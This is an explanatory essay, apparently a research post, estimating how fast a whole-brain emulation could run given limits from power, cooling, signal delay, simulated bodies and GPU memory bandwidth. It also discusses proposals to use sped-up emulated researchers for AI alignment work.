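| 1,000× | 2.2 GW | 20 kW |
| 10,000× | 22 GW | 200 kW |
| 1,000,000× | 2.2 TW | 20 MW |

For comparison, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) gives 21 MW for the supercomputer Frontier and 1.2 TW for all power stations in the United States.

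The 2.2 MW could easily be too low. It covers only the processors, running a small network that does not learn. Neurons in the cortical microcircuit also fire about three times a second, which would triple the power. The average in a real brain is unlikely to be much higher, since *Energetics of the brain and AI* estimates that the brain's energy supply can support at most 3.1 spikes per neuron per second. The table assumes that an event takes the same energy at every speed, but real hardware wastes power on idle circuits when it runs slowly and needs higher voltages when it runs fast.

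More detailed models need far more power. Stiefel and Coggan started from a simulation of 10 million neurons by the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to model the mouse brain in biological detail. It drew 270 kW, which they scaled up to 2.7 GW for a human brain. But the simulation took about eight hours to compute one second of activity, so a real-time version would need about 78 TW, or 65 times US generating capacity. (They put the slowdown at 300,000, but eight hours is only about 29,000 seconds.)

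The physicist Lawrence Krauss had earlier claimed that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 TW. Sandberg replied that at 25 nJ per operation, a typical figure at the time, Krauss's figure implied 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, more than most estimates for the brain. He wrote that assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". The 2.2 MW figure is open to a similar objection because, although the energy per event was measured, the calculation assumes that point neurons are detailed enough.

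Hardware is also becoming more efficient. Nvidia says its new racks produce about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation (Hsiao 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). That gain applies to language models and may not carry over to simulating spiking neurons. If it did, an emulation running at 100 times real time would draw 22 MW, about as much as the Frontier supercomputer.

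### Combining heat with signal delay

Suppose that a cooling system can remove h watts from each cubic metre of the machine, and that the emulation draws P₀ in real time. At speed factor a it draws aP₀, so a cubical machine must have sides of at least

L = (aP₀/h)^(1/3)

Signal delay limits the speed factor to Dv/L, where v is the speed of signals in the machine and D is the biological time available for a spike to cross it. Putting the two together gives

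a ≤ (Dv)^(3/4) × (h/P₀)^(1/4)

These estimates assume that h is 100,000 W/m³, roughly what a rack in a modern AI data centre achieves, that signals travel at 1.5 × 10⁸ m/s, and that P₀ is 2.2 MW. If the delay D between any two neurons can be as short as 0.1 ms, the ceiling is about 630×, for a machine 24 m wide that draws 1.4 GW. If the machine keeps the brain's layout, D is the 2.5 ms that the fastest fibres take to cross the brain, and the ceiling rises to about 7,000×, for a machine 54 m wide that draws 15 GW. Both ceilings assume that the farthest a signal must travel is the machine's width. The diagonal of a cube is 1.7 times its width, and using that distance instead would lower the ceilings by about a third.

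Because of the fourth root, the speed ceilings depend only weakly on cooling and efficiency. Better cooling allows a smaller machine and therefore a faster emulation, but the faster emulation gives off more heat, which requires a larger machine. A tenfold improvement in h or P₀ raises the speed by a factor of only 1.8, and a tenfold gain in speed requires a 10,000-fold improvement. The next table keeps h at 100,000 W/m³ and varies the energy per event.

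| Power at 1× | Ceiling, any pair at 0.1 ms | Power at that speed | Ceiling, brain-like layout | Power at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 MW (13 nJ per event) | 630× | 1.4 GW | 7,000× | 15 GW |
| 220 kW (1.3 nJ) | 1,100× | 240 MW | 12,000× | 2.7 GW |
| 22 kW (0.13 nJ) | 2,000× | 44 MW | 22,000× | 490 MW |
| 20 W (as efficient as the brain) | 11,000× | 230 kW | 127,000× | 2.5 MW |

Efficiency matters much more when the electricity supply is the limit. With 1 GW, an emulation that draws 2.2 MW in real time could reach only about 450×, whatever its layout. Using a tenth of the energy per event would allow ten times the speed, up to the delay limit. The 78 TW model draws 35 million times as much power. Its ceilings are still 8× and 90×, but running it at even 8× would take more than 600 TW.

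The formula calculates the machine's size from its heat output, which does not work at low speeds. For a machine running in real time at 2.2 MW, it gives only 22 m³ of cooled space. Holding the synapses would take about 2.3 million Graphcore processors, leaving less than 10 cm³ for each, including its share of boards, cables and pipes. At 630× real time, the cooled space is 14,000 m³, or about 6 litres per processor.

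### What cooling systems achieve

The brain gives off about 15 kW/m³ of heat. Blood flowing at 750 to 1,000 ml a minute carries this heat away and warms by 0.3 to 0.4 °C. Sandberg calls this relatively tight, because the blood arrives already at body temperature. A brain-sized machine running a million times faster, using as much energy per thought as the brain, would have to shed 20 MW of heat from a volume of little more than a litre. Even if its cooling water could warm by 40 °C, it would need 120 litres a second.

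By DeBenedictis's figures, heat sinks can remove about 100 W per square centimetre of chip, and so can microchannels, which are fine grooves that carry liquid close to the circuits. The Cerebras WSE-2 dissipates 23 kW over a whole wafer, or about 50 W/cm². But boards, cables, power supplies and pipes take up most of the space around a chip, so a machine produces far less heat per cubic metre than these figures suggest.

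Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a data centre near Atlanta with liquid-cooled racks of about 140 kW each. A rack occupies roughly 1.6 m³, so its power density is about 90 kW/m³. Microsoft calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck" and put the racks on two floors to shorten the cables between them. If aisles and other equipment tripled the volume, the ceilings on the emulation's speed would fall by about a quarter.

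Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack expected to be 600kW* reported plans for a denser rack called Kyber, due in 2027. James (2026) says in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that analysts blame the reported delay on the midplane, a circuit board inside the rack. Hale (2026) says in *Nvidia’s direct-to-chip liquid cooling is a sustainability and a performance win* that Nvidia's Rubin systems will use coolant at 45 °C, which can lose its heat to outdoor air in most climates without refrigeration.

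Small devices can remove far more heat per unit volume than rack cooling systems. *Heat exchangers modeled on retia mirabilia might reach 4 TW/m³* (Sitaker, 2014) cites a microchannel heat exchanger from Karlsruhe that transferred 18 GW per cubic metre with a temperature difference of 10 °C. Drexler designed a cooling system with channels that branch into ever finer ones, like blood vessels. DeBenedictis writes that it could remove 10 kW from a cube 1 cm wide, but his table gives 100 kW/cm². The slide *Entropy transport (cooling) technologies* lists 10 kW/cm², so the table is probably wrong.

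The table below gives the ceilings for a 2.2 MW emulation at each level of cooling.

| Cooling | Heat removed per m³ | Ceiling, any pair at 0.1 ms | Ceiling, brain-like layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 15 kW | 390× | 4,400× |
| BrainScaleS wafer module, at 2 kW | 53 kW | 530× | 6,000× |
| Microsoft rack, 140 kW | 90 kW | 610× | 6,800× |
| Kyber rack, 600 kW | 380 kW | 870× | 9,800× |
| Chips 1 mm apart with coolant between them | 1 GW | 6,300× | 70,000× |
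| Drexler's branching channels | 10 GW | 11,000× | 124,000× |
| Karlsruhe heat exchanger | 18 GW | 13,000× | 144,000× |

The Kyber figure assumes a rack of ordinary size and leaves out a second rack for power and cooling equipment. The last two rows are even more optimistic, because they assume a heat exchanger that fills the machine, which leaves no room for processors. The machine in the bottom row would also need at least 28 GW of electricity.

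### Getting the coolant in and out

A machine's volume grows faster than its surface, so cooling could limit its size. DeBenedictis treats the surface as the limit, since all the coolant has to cross it. By his figures, water moving at 1 m/s and warming by 15 °C carries 63 MW per square metre of pipe opening. The 24 m machine would need 22 m² of inlets and the same area of outlets, out of a surface of about 3,500 m². Air at 3 m/s carries only 45 kW per square metre, so its inlets would need nine times the machine's surface area.

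Hanson (2013) considered the same problem for whole cities of computers in *A Future Of Pipes*. He argued that branching pipes can bring coolant close to every point, and that the share of the city's volume taken up by pipes rises by only a constant amount each time that volume doubles. In *City Travel Scaling* he added that higher pressure can make up for a shortage of pipe volume. The rule cannot hold at every size, because the coolant still has to enter through the surface. But at 100,000 W/m³, using DeBenedictis's figures for water, the surface would not limit cooling until the machine was nearly 2 km wide.

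Hanson expects pipes to fill about half of such a city. Giving half of an emulation's machine to extra pipes would halve h but lower the ceilings by only 16 per cent. The piping would still be extensive. Converge Digest reports 117 km of mechanical piping at Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests pumping in a slurry of ice and taking out nearly boiling water. If half the slurry is ice, each kilogram removes about 3.5 times as much heat as water that warms by 40 °C. The hardware would have to work at close to 100 °C. By the fourth-root rule, the emulation could run at most 37 per cent faster.

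### Stacked chips

Stacking chips shortens the distance between them, but a stack cooled only from the top has to lose all its heat through one face. If that face can pass 100 W/cm², ten layers can give off only 10 W/cm² each. Running coolant between the layers avoids this limit. If coolant can remove 100 W/cm² from every layer and the layers are 1 mm apart, it can remove 1 GW/m³ from the stack, as in the table above. At that density, a machine running at 6,300× real time would be 2.4 m wide and draw 14 GW.

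In *Nanocomputer Systems Engineering*, Frank expects that storage made of many layers of nanoscale devices will stay cool only with reversible computing. Memory is easier to stack than logic because most of it is idle at any moment. DeBenedictis predicted that logic covering about 1 per cent of a chip would bring the chip to its heat limit, leaving the rest for memory. This suits an emulation, which has to store each synapse all the time, although a synapse may carry only one spike per second of brain time.

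### Short bursts of speed

A machine can run faster than its cooling allows until it gets too hot. DeBenedictis includes such pulsed running in his model and suggests microsecond pulses for densely packed transistors. The amount of brain time an emulation can run in one pulse does not depend on its speed, because each second of brain time produces the same heat. A cubic metre of silicon absorbs about 66 MJ as it warms by 40 °C. At 2.2 MJ per second of brain time, that is enough for 30 seconds of brain time, which would take 0.3 ms at 100,000×.

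A brain-sized block of silicon that computed as efficiently as the brain could absorb the heat from about 70 minutes of thought, and at 1,000,000× real time it would finish that thinking in 4 ms. Cooling it at 100,000 W/m³ would then take 11 minutes, so its average speed would be about 6.5×, the same speed it could sustain without bursts. Bursts would help an emulation react to an emergency, but they would not let it get more done in a day.

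### Running cooler but slower

The power of a reversible machine rises with the square of its speed, so the combined limit becomes

a ≤ (Dv)^(3/5) × (h/P₀)^(1/5)

A reversible machine that drew 20 W in real time would reach about 1,800× if any two neurons may have a 0.1 ms delay between them, and 12,000× with a brain-like layout. If the energy per event stayed constant, a machine that drew 20 W in real time would reach 11,000× and 127,000× in those two cases. To match those speeds, a reversible machine would have to draw much less than 20 W in real time.

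Cost may favour lower speeds still. Hanson supposes that a reversible processor running at speed s costs p per unit of time for the hardware and qs² for energy and cooling. Each operation then costs

p/s + qs

which is lowest when s = √(p/q) and the two terms are equal. Doubling the speed from there raises the cost of each operation by 25 per cent, and running ten times faster makes it five times as expensive.

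## Simulating a body and surroundings at the same speed

A brain works in a loop with its body. It sends commands to the muscles, the body moves, and the senses report the result in time to shape the next command. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the neuroscientist Rachel Wilson compares earlier maps of the fly's nervous system, which left the body out, to "a brain in a vat."

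If an emulation ran at 1,000× and its senses ran at normal speed, this loop would fail. One second of outside time would last nearly 17 minutes for the emulation, so a half-second stumble would take about eight minutes. A screen that refreshes 60 times a second would show a new picture every 17 seconds. A 440 Hz musical note would vibrate less than once every two seconds, far too slowly to hear. Critics of fast emulation add that cutting off all input would not solve the problem, because a person in total isolation would go insane.

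The usual reply is that a computer can also simulate the senses and surroundings and run them at the same speed as the brain, so nothing would seem unusual to the emulation. This works only if the simulated world can run that fast, and the objection still applies to an emulation that has to deal with the real world.

### What a simulated world would cost

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished an adequate simulation, which gives an emulation enough input to function and act, from a convincing one, which is hard or impossible to tell from reality. In 2008 they thought game engines could probably already provide adequate surroundings, though a person might find them confining. The table gives their estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a more realistic body and world in real time, in teraFLOPS (trillions of operations a second), with the brain for comparison.

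| Part | TeraFLOPS at 1× | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Body | about 100 | soft-tissue model of 30 muscles, scaled up to about 600 |
| Vision | 518–1,037 | photorealistic pictures, 30 a second |
| Hearing | up to 16 | all the air vibrations in a room 2 m wide |
| Touch | – | updates about 1,000 times a second |
| Brain, level 4 | 1 million | spiking network |
| Brain, level 5 | 10 billion | neurons with compartments |

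They concluded that simulating convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred teraFLOPS. That is less than the upper figure for vision alone, which they considered a possible overestimate because the eye sees sharply only at the centre of its view. At 500 teraFLOPS, the surroundings would need 0.05 per cent as much computing as a level 4 brain. This share is the same at any speed because both computing requirements rise in proportion to speed.

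The simulation can also be approximate. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a finding that people accept a 20 per cent change in an object's length when they are not paying attention to it, and 3 per cent when they are. Current simulators come fairly close to reality in simple scenes. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with a real experiment in which a steel ball rolled into a stack of 27 small wooden cubes. In six of them, the best match between simulated and real positions left an average gap of 2.5 to 5.4 cm. An emulated person would be unlikely to notice such an error in a pile of scattered blocks. In the seventh, too little friction let the cubes slide about 2 m too far, which anyone would notice.

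Simulating other people takes much more computing than simulating objects. A character who could hold a real conversation might need as much computing as another emulation, and Hanson expects this to be too much for most virtual worlds. For company, an emulation would therefore need other emulations running at the same speed. Hanson predicts that emulations will cluster at a few common speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it.

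### How fast a single scene can run

A simulation that needs little computation will not necessarily run fast. The roadmap's estimate for the body comes from a model of arm muscles that took 240 seconds to compute each frame on one processor. At 30 frames a second, that is 7,200 times slower than real time. More processors would speed it up only to the extent that the work on each frame could be divided among them.

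A physics engine, the program that moves objects in a virtual world, advances in timesteps, as a brain simulation does. At each step it finds which objects are touching, solves for the forces between them, and moves everything slightly. The next step starts from the new positions.

Robotics researchers use physics engines to train robots by trial and error. They run thousands of copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor and report the total steps per second across all copies. An emulation would need only one scene, so this total is a poor guide to how fast its world could run.

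*LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of speed with a model of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. It used the physics engine MuJoCo and MuJoCo Warp, the version for graphics processors. Each of its steps covers 20 ms and contains four 5 ms physics steps. The table also includes results from Zhang and colleagues, who simulated a robot arm in 10 ms steps and ran as many copies as each simulator could support.

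| Scene and software | Hardware | Copies | Total steps per second | Speed factor of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, MuJoCo | Intel desktop processor | 1 | 1,126–1,957 | 23–39× |
| Humanoid, MuJoCo Warp | RTX 4090 graphics processor | 1 | 402–580 | 8–12× |
| Humanoid, MuJoCo Warp | RTX 4090 | 8,192 | 378,000–728,000 | 0.9–1.8× |
| Robot arm, Genesis | RTX 5070 graphics processor | 131,072 | 11.1 million | 0.85× |
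| Robot arm, Isaac Lab | RTX 5070 | 32,768 | 1.9 million | 0.56× |
| Robot arm, MuJoCo Warp | RTX 5070 | 524,288 | 3.5 million | 0.07× |

The largest total in the table, 11.1 million steps a second, comes from scenes that each ran slower than real time. The fastest single scene ran on an ordinary processor. MuJoCo's documentation likewise recommends the graphics-processor version for high throughput and the ordinary-processor version for low latency. An older graphics-processor version can be ten times slower than the ordinary one on a single scene.

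A single scene can probably run somewhat faster than 39×. In a test of the physics alone, MuJoCo's developers simulated a humanoid on a 64-core AMD processor with 128 threads and reached 1.8 million steps a second, or about 14,000 per thread. If each step covers 5 ms of simulated time, each thread would run at 70× real time. Two threads share each core, so a scene with a core to itself might run up to twice as fast.

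Totals for Isaac, Nvidia's family of robot simulators, are harder to convert into multiples of real time. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), the early version, Isaac Gym, completed 150,000 steps a second across 16,384 simulated robot hands, or only about nine per hand. Its successor reached more than 900,000 frames a second on eight graphics processors, or about 55 per scene, but its developers did not publish the physics timestep. *Isaac Lab* (2025) notes that speed can also depend on how fast a single processor core runs, because other work has to wait for parts of the physics and the training loop.

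### Touch, sound and sight at high speed

Touch requires the most frequent updates. If the simulated body needs an update every millisecond and each update takes as long as a physics step in the humanoid test, the Intel processor could run the body at 4.5 to 8× real time. The AMD processor, at 14,000 steps a second, could run it at 14×. The fastest simulation of the cortical microcircuit runs at 22.7×, so on either processor a body with realistic touch would lag behind a brain running at that speed.

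At 1,000×, the engine would have to finish each update in 1 µs. The fastest molecular dynamics machines complete their steps in about that time, but the metal simulations are easier to compute because each atom pushes only on nearby atoms. A push on a person's hand changes the forces in the arm, back and legs almost at once, so the engine has to solve for the whole body together. It usually does this in several rounds, each starting from the result of the last.

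MuJoCo Warp handles hundreds of movable parts well if they form separate groups and most are at rest, as in a room full of furniture, because it can skip the stationary ones. It performs less well on a single connected mechanism with more than about 60 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), and a human body model described in the roadmap has over 300.

Sound needs even shorter timesteps but is easier to compute in parallel. To cover the range of human hearing, a step-by-step simulation of air vibrations needs at least 40,000 steps a second, or 40 million at 1,000×. But the equations for ordinary sound are linear, so a computer can calculate many timesteps at once, which it cannot do directly for spiking neurons or colliding objects. For vision, 30 pictures per subjective second become 30,000 a second at 1,000×, or one every 33 µs. Extra processors help here too, because each can draw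 a different part of the picture.

Designers could also make the simulated world simpler. Hanson expects most ems to work in virtual offices, where a person mainly sits, reads, types and talks. A cruder simulated body and fewer moving objects would be enough for that work, at least for a while. Nobody knows how much physical realism a person would need to stay well over years of subjective time.

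### Fly brains in simulated bodies

Researchers have connected whole-brain models to simulated bodies for nematode worms and, more recently, for fruit flies. In Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a company working on brain emulation describes a model of about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 50 million synapses, based on a map of a real fly's brain. Its virtual body has 87 joints and runs in MuJoCo. The program repeats four steps:

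1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model computes its response.
3. A few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body set simple controls, such as walking speed and turning.
4. The body moves, which changes what the senses detect.

The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Its brain and body exchange information every 15 ms of biological time, which Eon Systems warns may be too slow for some behaviours. At 1,000 times real time, even this exchange would have to happen every 15 µs.

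The demonstration is weaker evidence of a working emulation than it looks. A fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, but the model uses only a handful. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into leg movements. The visual input hardly affects what the simulated fly does, and the brain model does not include learning or hunger.

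In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading lifelike movement can be. They connected a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. They randomly linked 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically, although worms have no legs. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because only the artificial network learned.

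A human emulation needs a connection between brain and body that is correct as well as fast. If engineers matched the wrong nerve signals to a muscle or a patch of skin, a trained controller could mask the mistake from an observer while the emulated person felt something quite different. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that new emulations would need time to learn to use their unfamiliar bodies.

### Waiting for the outside world

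Speeding up the simulated world does not speed up the real one. An emulation running at 1,000× real time would experience a one-second wait for a person's reply as 17 minutes, and a one-day wait for a parcel as 2.7 years. Waiting for physical experiments would slow its research in the same way.

Distance also causes delays between fast minds. Hanson argues that people can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals take less time than their reactions. For ems at 1,000×, he puts the greatest distance at 15 km. Light covers 15 km and returns in 100 µs, which is 0.1 s of subjective time at that speed. The limit falls in proportion as the speed rises:

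| Speed factor | Subjective wait for a one-second reply | Subjective wait for a one-day delivery | Greatest distance for easy conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 10 seconds | 10 days | 1,500 km |
| 100× | 1.7 minutes | 100 days | 150 km |
| 1,000× | 17 minutes | 2.7 years | 15 km |
| 10,000× | 2.8 hours | 27 years | 1.5 km |
| 1,000,000× | 12 days | 2,700 years | 15 m |

These distances assume that signals travel at the speed of light, and would be a third shorter in optical fibre. At 1,000×, emulations anywhere in a medium-sized city could talk normally, while at 1,000,000× they would have to be in the same building.

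Controlling a robot would be frustrating at these speeds. Al-Hafez and colleagues controlled a real humanoid robot by sending it new joint positions 50 times a second. At that rate, an emulation running at 1,000× would wait 20 subjective seconds between commands, and the robot's limbs would seem to move very slowly.

Smaller robots could respond faster. A limb a thousand times shorter can complete the same movement in a thousandth of the time without its tip moving any faster. Hanson therefore expects that a body would have to shrink in proportion to the em's speed to feel natural to control, which makes it about a millimetre tall at 1,000×. To the em, gravity would seem much weaker and wind much stronger. An object dropped from a height of 1 mm takes 14 ms to land, or 14 subjective seconds. The brain hardware would be far too large to fit inside such a body, so it would have to control the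 body from nearby. The robot would also be too small to operate equipment built for people.

Hanson expects emulations to be able to change speed, so one could slow down while it dealt with people or full-sized machines. This would spare it boredom and save computing power, but replies would arrive no sooner. At 1,000×, a half-hour trip across a city would take three subjective weeks. Hanson expects emulations at that speed to make physical goods very close to where they use them and to have little interest in space travel.

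## Estimates for a human emulation and scenarios of fast emulated researchers

A fast emulation of a researcher could do years of work in months. Some people who worry about advanced AI hope to use such emulations to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would scan the brains of trusted researchers, copy the emulations, and run the copies at high speed until the copies solved the problem.

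### Who has proposed it

David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, gave a talk on a scanning plan that he thought might produce human emulations before 2040 with unlimited funding. He discussed it with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and the host, forum user jacobjacob, in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The plan appealed to jacobjacob because most others try to slow AI down or make alignment researchers more productive, whereas this one would "simply" run the researchers faster. He also thought an emulated person might be easier to trust than a language model. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* goes further, treating a sped-up copy of a person as proof that a more capable mind can share a less capable one's goals, though it adds that a copy forced to work constantly might turn against the original.

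The participants in the dialogue did not name a speed. Writers who do usually choose a high one. A typical emulation in Hanson's scenario runs at 1,000 times real time, Yudkowsky and Soares use 10,000 times, and Bostrom's examples go up to 1,000,000 times.

Commenters on the dialogue disagreed about whether extra thinking time would be enough to solve alignment. One expected that today's researchers could solve it in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another guessed that they would settle on a plausible but wrong answer, and that everyone would die when they used it. The second commenter had more hope for emulations that could be made smarter. A century of research would take 20 calendar years at 5×, one year at 100× and about five weeks at 1,000×, so the disagreement matters mainly if high speeds are possible.

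Memory is a more basic problem. Dalrymple wrote that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Jacobjacob suggested that a maths olympiad medallist, emulated as they were just before the exam, might still do well in it. A commenter replied that the medallist had done most of the learning in the preceding months, and that an emulated physicist who could not build on new ideas would never write groundbreaking papers. That seems right for alignment research too, since it takes a long time and even a thousand subjective years would help little if the emulation forgot each day's work. Dalrymple doubted that even emulations with working memories would "save the world", which is part of why he stopped pursuing the idea.

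### The 5× estimate

The most detailed public estimate of speed appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Its author concluded that a human emulation on AI chips could run at up to about 5× real time and would cost about $40,000 an hour. Anthropic's model Claude helped write the main text and wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed hardware calculation.

The estimate starts from a scenario in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses whose strength varies over short periods. A simulation that updated all 170 trillion synapses every 0.1 ms would need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second of brain time. The estimate assumes fewer operations because the simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. It also includes long-term learning, which roughly doubles the memory each synapse needs.

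Memory determines the number of chips. Storing the synapses takes about 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs about 40,000 H100s. The author's central estimate of 20,000 assumes engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses, and the lowest estimate of 10,000 assumes they can delete most of them. Nobody has tested either assumption on a detailed brain model.

If the emulation is split evenly across 20,000 H100 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons. Updating a neuron takes about 345 operations per timestep, and an H100 can do 130 trillion operations a second at reduced precision, so each chip needs about 11 µs to update its neurons. At 5× real time, each 0.1 ms timestep must finish in 20 µs, which leaves about 9 µs for synapses and communication. At 10×, the limit is 10 µs, which is too short even for the neuron updates.

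The table repeats the neuron calculation for all three fleet sizes. The costs assume $2 per chip per hour.

| H100s | Memory needed | Neurons per chip | Time to update neurons | Ceiling from this step alone | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 petabyte | 8.6 million | 23 µs | 4.4× | $20,000 |
| 20,000 | 2 petabytes | 4.3 million | 11 µs | 8.8× | $40,000 |
| 40,000 | 3.5 petabytes | 2.2 million | 5.7 µs | 18× | $80,000 |

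The cheapest fleet could not reach 5× real time, and the most expensive one has the highest maximum speed. The cost range and the speed figure therefore do not apply to the same machine.

Zanichelli and colleagues mainly consider real-time emulation. They think a real-time human emulation may be feasible in the not-too-distant future, at first on a cluster about as capable as xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s. They put its theoretical peak at more than 100 exaFLOPS (10²⁰ operations a second). The LessWrong author objects that this peak depends on matrix-multiplication circuits, which a brain simulation cannot use. Without those circuits or the event-driven shortcut, the arithmetic would take about 209,000 H100s even in real time.

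According to both sources, moving data will probably be harder than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Their scenarios leave out long-term learning, so those emulations could not form new memories.

A commenter under *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* made a rougher estimate in 2023 by multiplying the hardware behind the language model GPT-4 by guesses for the brain's extra synapses, complexity and learning. The result was 1.2 million A100s, costing $30 billion. After someone questioned the synapse count, the commenter admitted it was ten times too high. The corrected figure of 120,000 A100s is three to twelve times the number of chips in the 2026 estimate.

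### Which inputs physics fixes

The number of neurons and synapses comes from the brain, and the 0.1 ms timestep comes from the way neurons behave. The 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, the rate of arithmetic and the time a message takes all depend on the choice of GPUs. The calculation does not use the speed of light. The 5× figure is therefore an estimate for one way to build an emulation, not a physical limit.

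It may even be too high for that kind of machine. The author checks whether the chips can read synapses from memory fast enough in real time, but not at 5×. If each synapse carries one spike per second of brain time and each spike moves 64 bytes, as the author assumes, the full set of synapses generates about 11 petabytes of memory traffic per second of brain time. The 40,000 H100s that hold these synapses can move 120 petabytes a second at best. But the synapses are scattered through memory, and the author expects such reads to achieve only 10 to 30 per cent of the peak:

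- at 10 per cent: 12 / 11 ≈ 1.1× real time
- at 30 per cent: 36 / 11 ≈ 3.3× real time

Deleting synapses hardly changes the result, because a smaller fleet of chips has proportionally less bandwidth. At three spikes a second, the emulation would run at or below real time. The neuron calculation is also optimistic, since it assumes that the chips do arithmetic at their peak rate, while CerebroSim's whole-brain runs reached about 1 per cent of peak. Each launch of work on a graphics processor also takes at least 2.5 µs, so four launches would take at least 10 µs, more than the 9 µs left over at 5×.

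Putting memory on the same chip as the processors, as the Cerebras wafers do, would remove much of this delay. Holding 3.5 petabytes would take about 81,000 WSE-3 wafers, with 1.2 neurons per core. If a core did one operation per cycle at 0.85 GHz, updating its neurons would take about 0.5 µs, which would allow 200× real time. The time a spike takes to cross a wafer would still limit the emulation to about 50×, unless neurons with very short delays between them were placed close together. The wafers would draw nearly 2 GW.

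The LessWrong author writes that speeds above 100× leave no time for computing, however many chips are used, because the time available for each simulation step falls to 1 µs, about as long as a network round trip. This is true for today's data-centre networks. Kauth and colleagues' design for simulating a billion neurons at 100× shows how a purpose-built network could do better, although nobody has built it.

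### What speed costs

Up to Hanson's "top cheap" speed, perhaps a million times human speed, a subjective hour of an em's thinking costs about the same however fast it runs. Above that speed, he expects each further 1 per cent of speed to add more than 1 per cent to the cost of running the em. This premium would grow without limit as the em approached the fastest feasible speed, which he guesses might be a billion times human speed. Very slow ems would also be expensive per hour of thinking, because their minds take up storage however little they think.

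On GPUs, the premium would start at a much lower speed. The 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour whether the emulation runs at 1× or 5×, so an hour of thinking costs $40,000 at 1× and $8,000 at 5×. Running faster than 5× requires more chips. The next table assumes that the 5× figure is correct and that the remaining 9 µs of each step is communication time that extra chips cannot shorten.

| H100s | Time per step | Speed factor | Cost per outside hour | Cost per subjective hour |
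|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 µs | 5× | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| 40,000 | 14.5 µs | 6.9× | $80,000 | $11,600 |
| 80,000 | 11.8 µs | 8.5× | $160,000 | $18,800 |
| 200,000 | 10.1 µs | 9.9× | $400,000 | $40,400 |

Adding more chips would not raise the speed above 11×. Hanson's account of the cost curve still applies, but the cheapest speed on these machines is about 5× rather than a million. Hardware designed for emulations would raise that speed.

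### One fast mind or many copies

If cost is proportional to speed, the same budget can buy one emulation at 100× or a hundred copies at 1×. Both do the same total amount of thinking in a given time. But if a fifth of a project has to be done in sequence and the copies split the rest evenly, they finish it only 4.8 times as fast as one person would, while the single emulation finishes it a hundred times as fast.

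Hanson gives further reasons to prefer speed. A single mind that does two related jobs does not have to explain one job to another worker. He imagines one very fast em writing every part of an intricate program, or filling the top thousand management posts in a large organisation. Speed also helps in races and negotiations. But one mind is less suited to each task than a team of specialists, and it loses time switching between tasks.

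On GPUs, the choice between faster emulations and more copies is easier because every copy needs its own full set of memory. Five copies at 1× would take five times as many chips as one copy at 5×, so it makes sense to run each emulation as fast as its chips allow and then add copies. The LessWrong post projected that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, and 1 per cent of those could run 20 emulations. At 5×, they would together do 100 years of thinking per calendar year for about $7 billion.

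The number of emulations that could run falls quickly if each one needs more computing. A commenter under *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* divided a world total of 10²² operations a second by the 2008 roadmap's estimates of what one emulation needs. The result was fewer than 10,000 emulations with simple spiking neurons, or at most one with compartments and ion channels.

High speed also gives an emulation of a trusted person more subjective time to change. A commenter under *A world of competing human emulations* said his values had shifted in ten years and expected a much faster copy to drift from him quickly. The reply was that people usually endorse the ways their values have changed. Ten subjective years pass in two calendar years at 5×, but in less than four days at 1,000×. The people relying on the emulation would have to notice any unwelcome change in that time.

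### How waiting limits the gain

An emulated alignment researcher may have to wait for a model to finish training, for an experiment to run, or for a person to approve the next step. Amdahl's law applies here too, because running the emulation faster does not shorten these waits. If waiting takes up 10 per cent of a project at normal speed, the project can finish at most ten times faster, however fast the emulation runs.

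The table shows how much subjective time an emulation experiences in one calendar year, and how many years of an ordinary researcher's progress it makes on a project in that year.

| Speed factor | Subjective time in a year | Progress with 1% waiting | Progress with 10% waiting | Progress with 50% waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5 years | 4.8 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 100× | 100 years | 50 years | 9.2 years | 2.0 years |
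| 1,000× | 1,000 years | 91 years | 9.9 years | 2.0 years |

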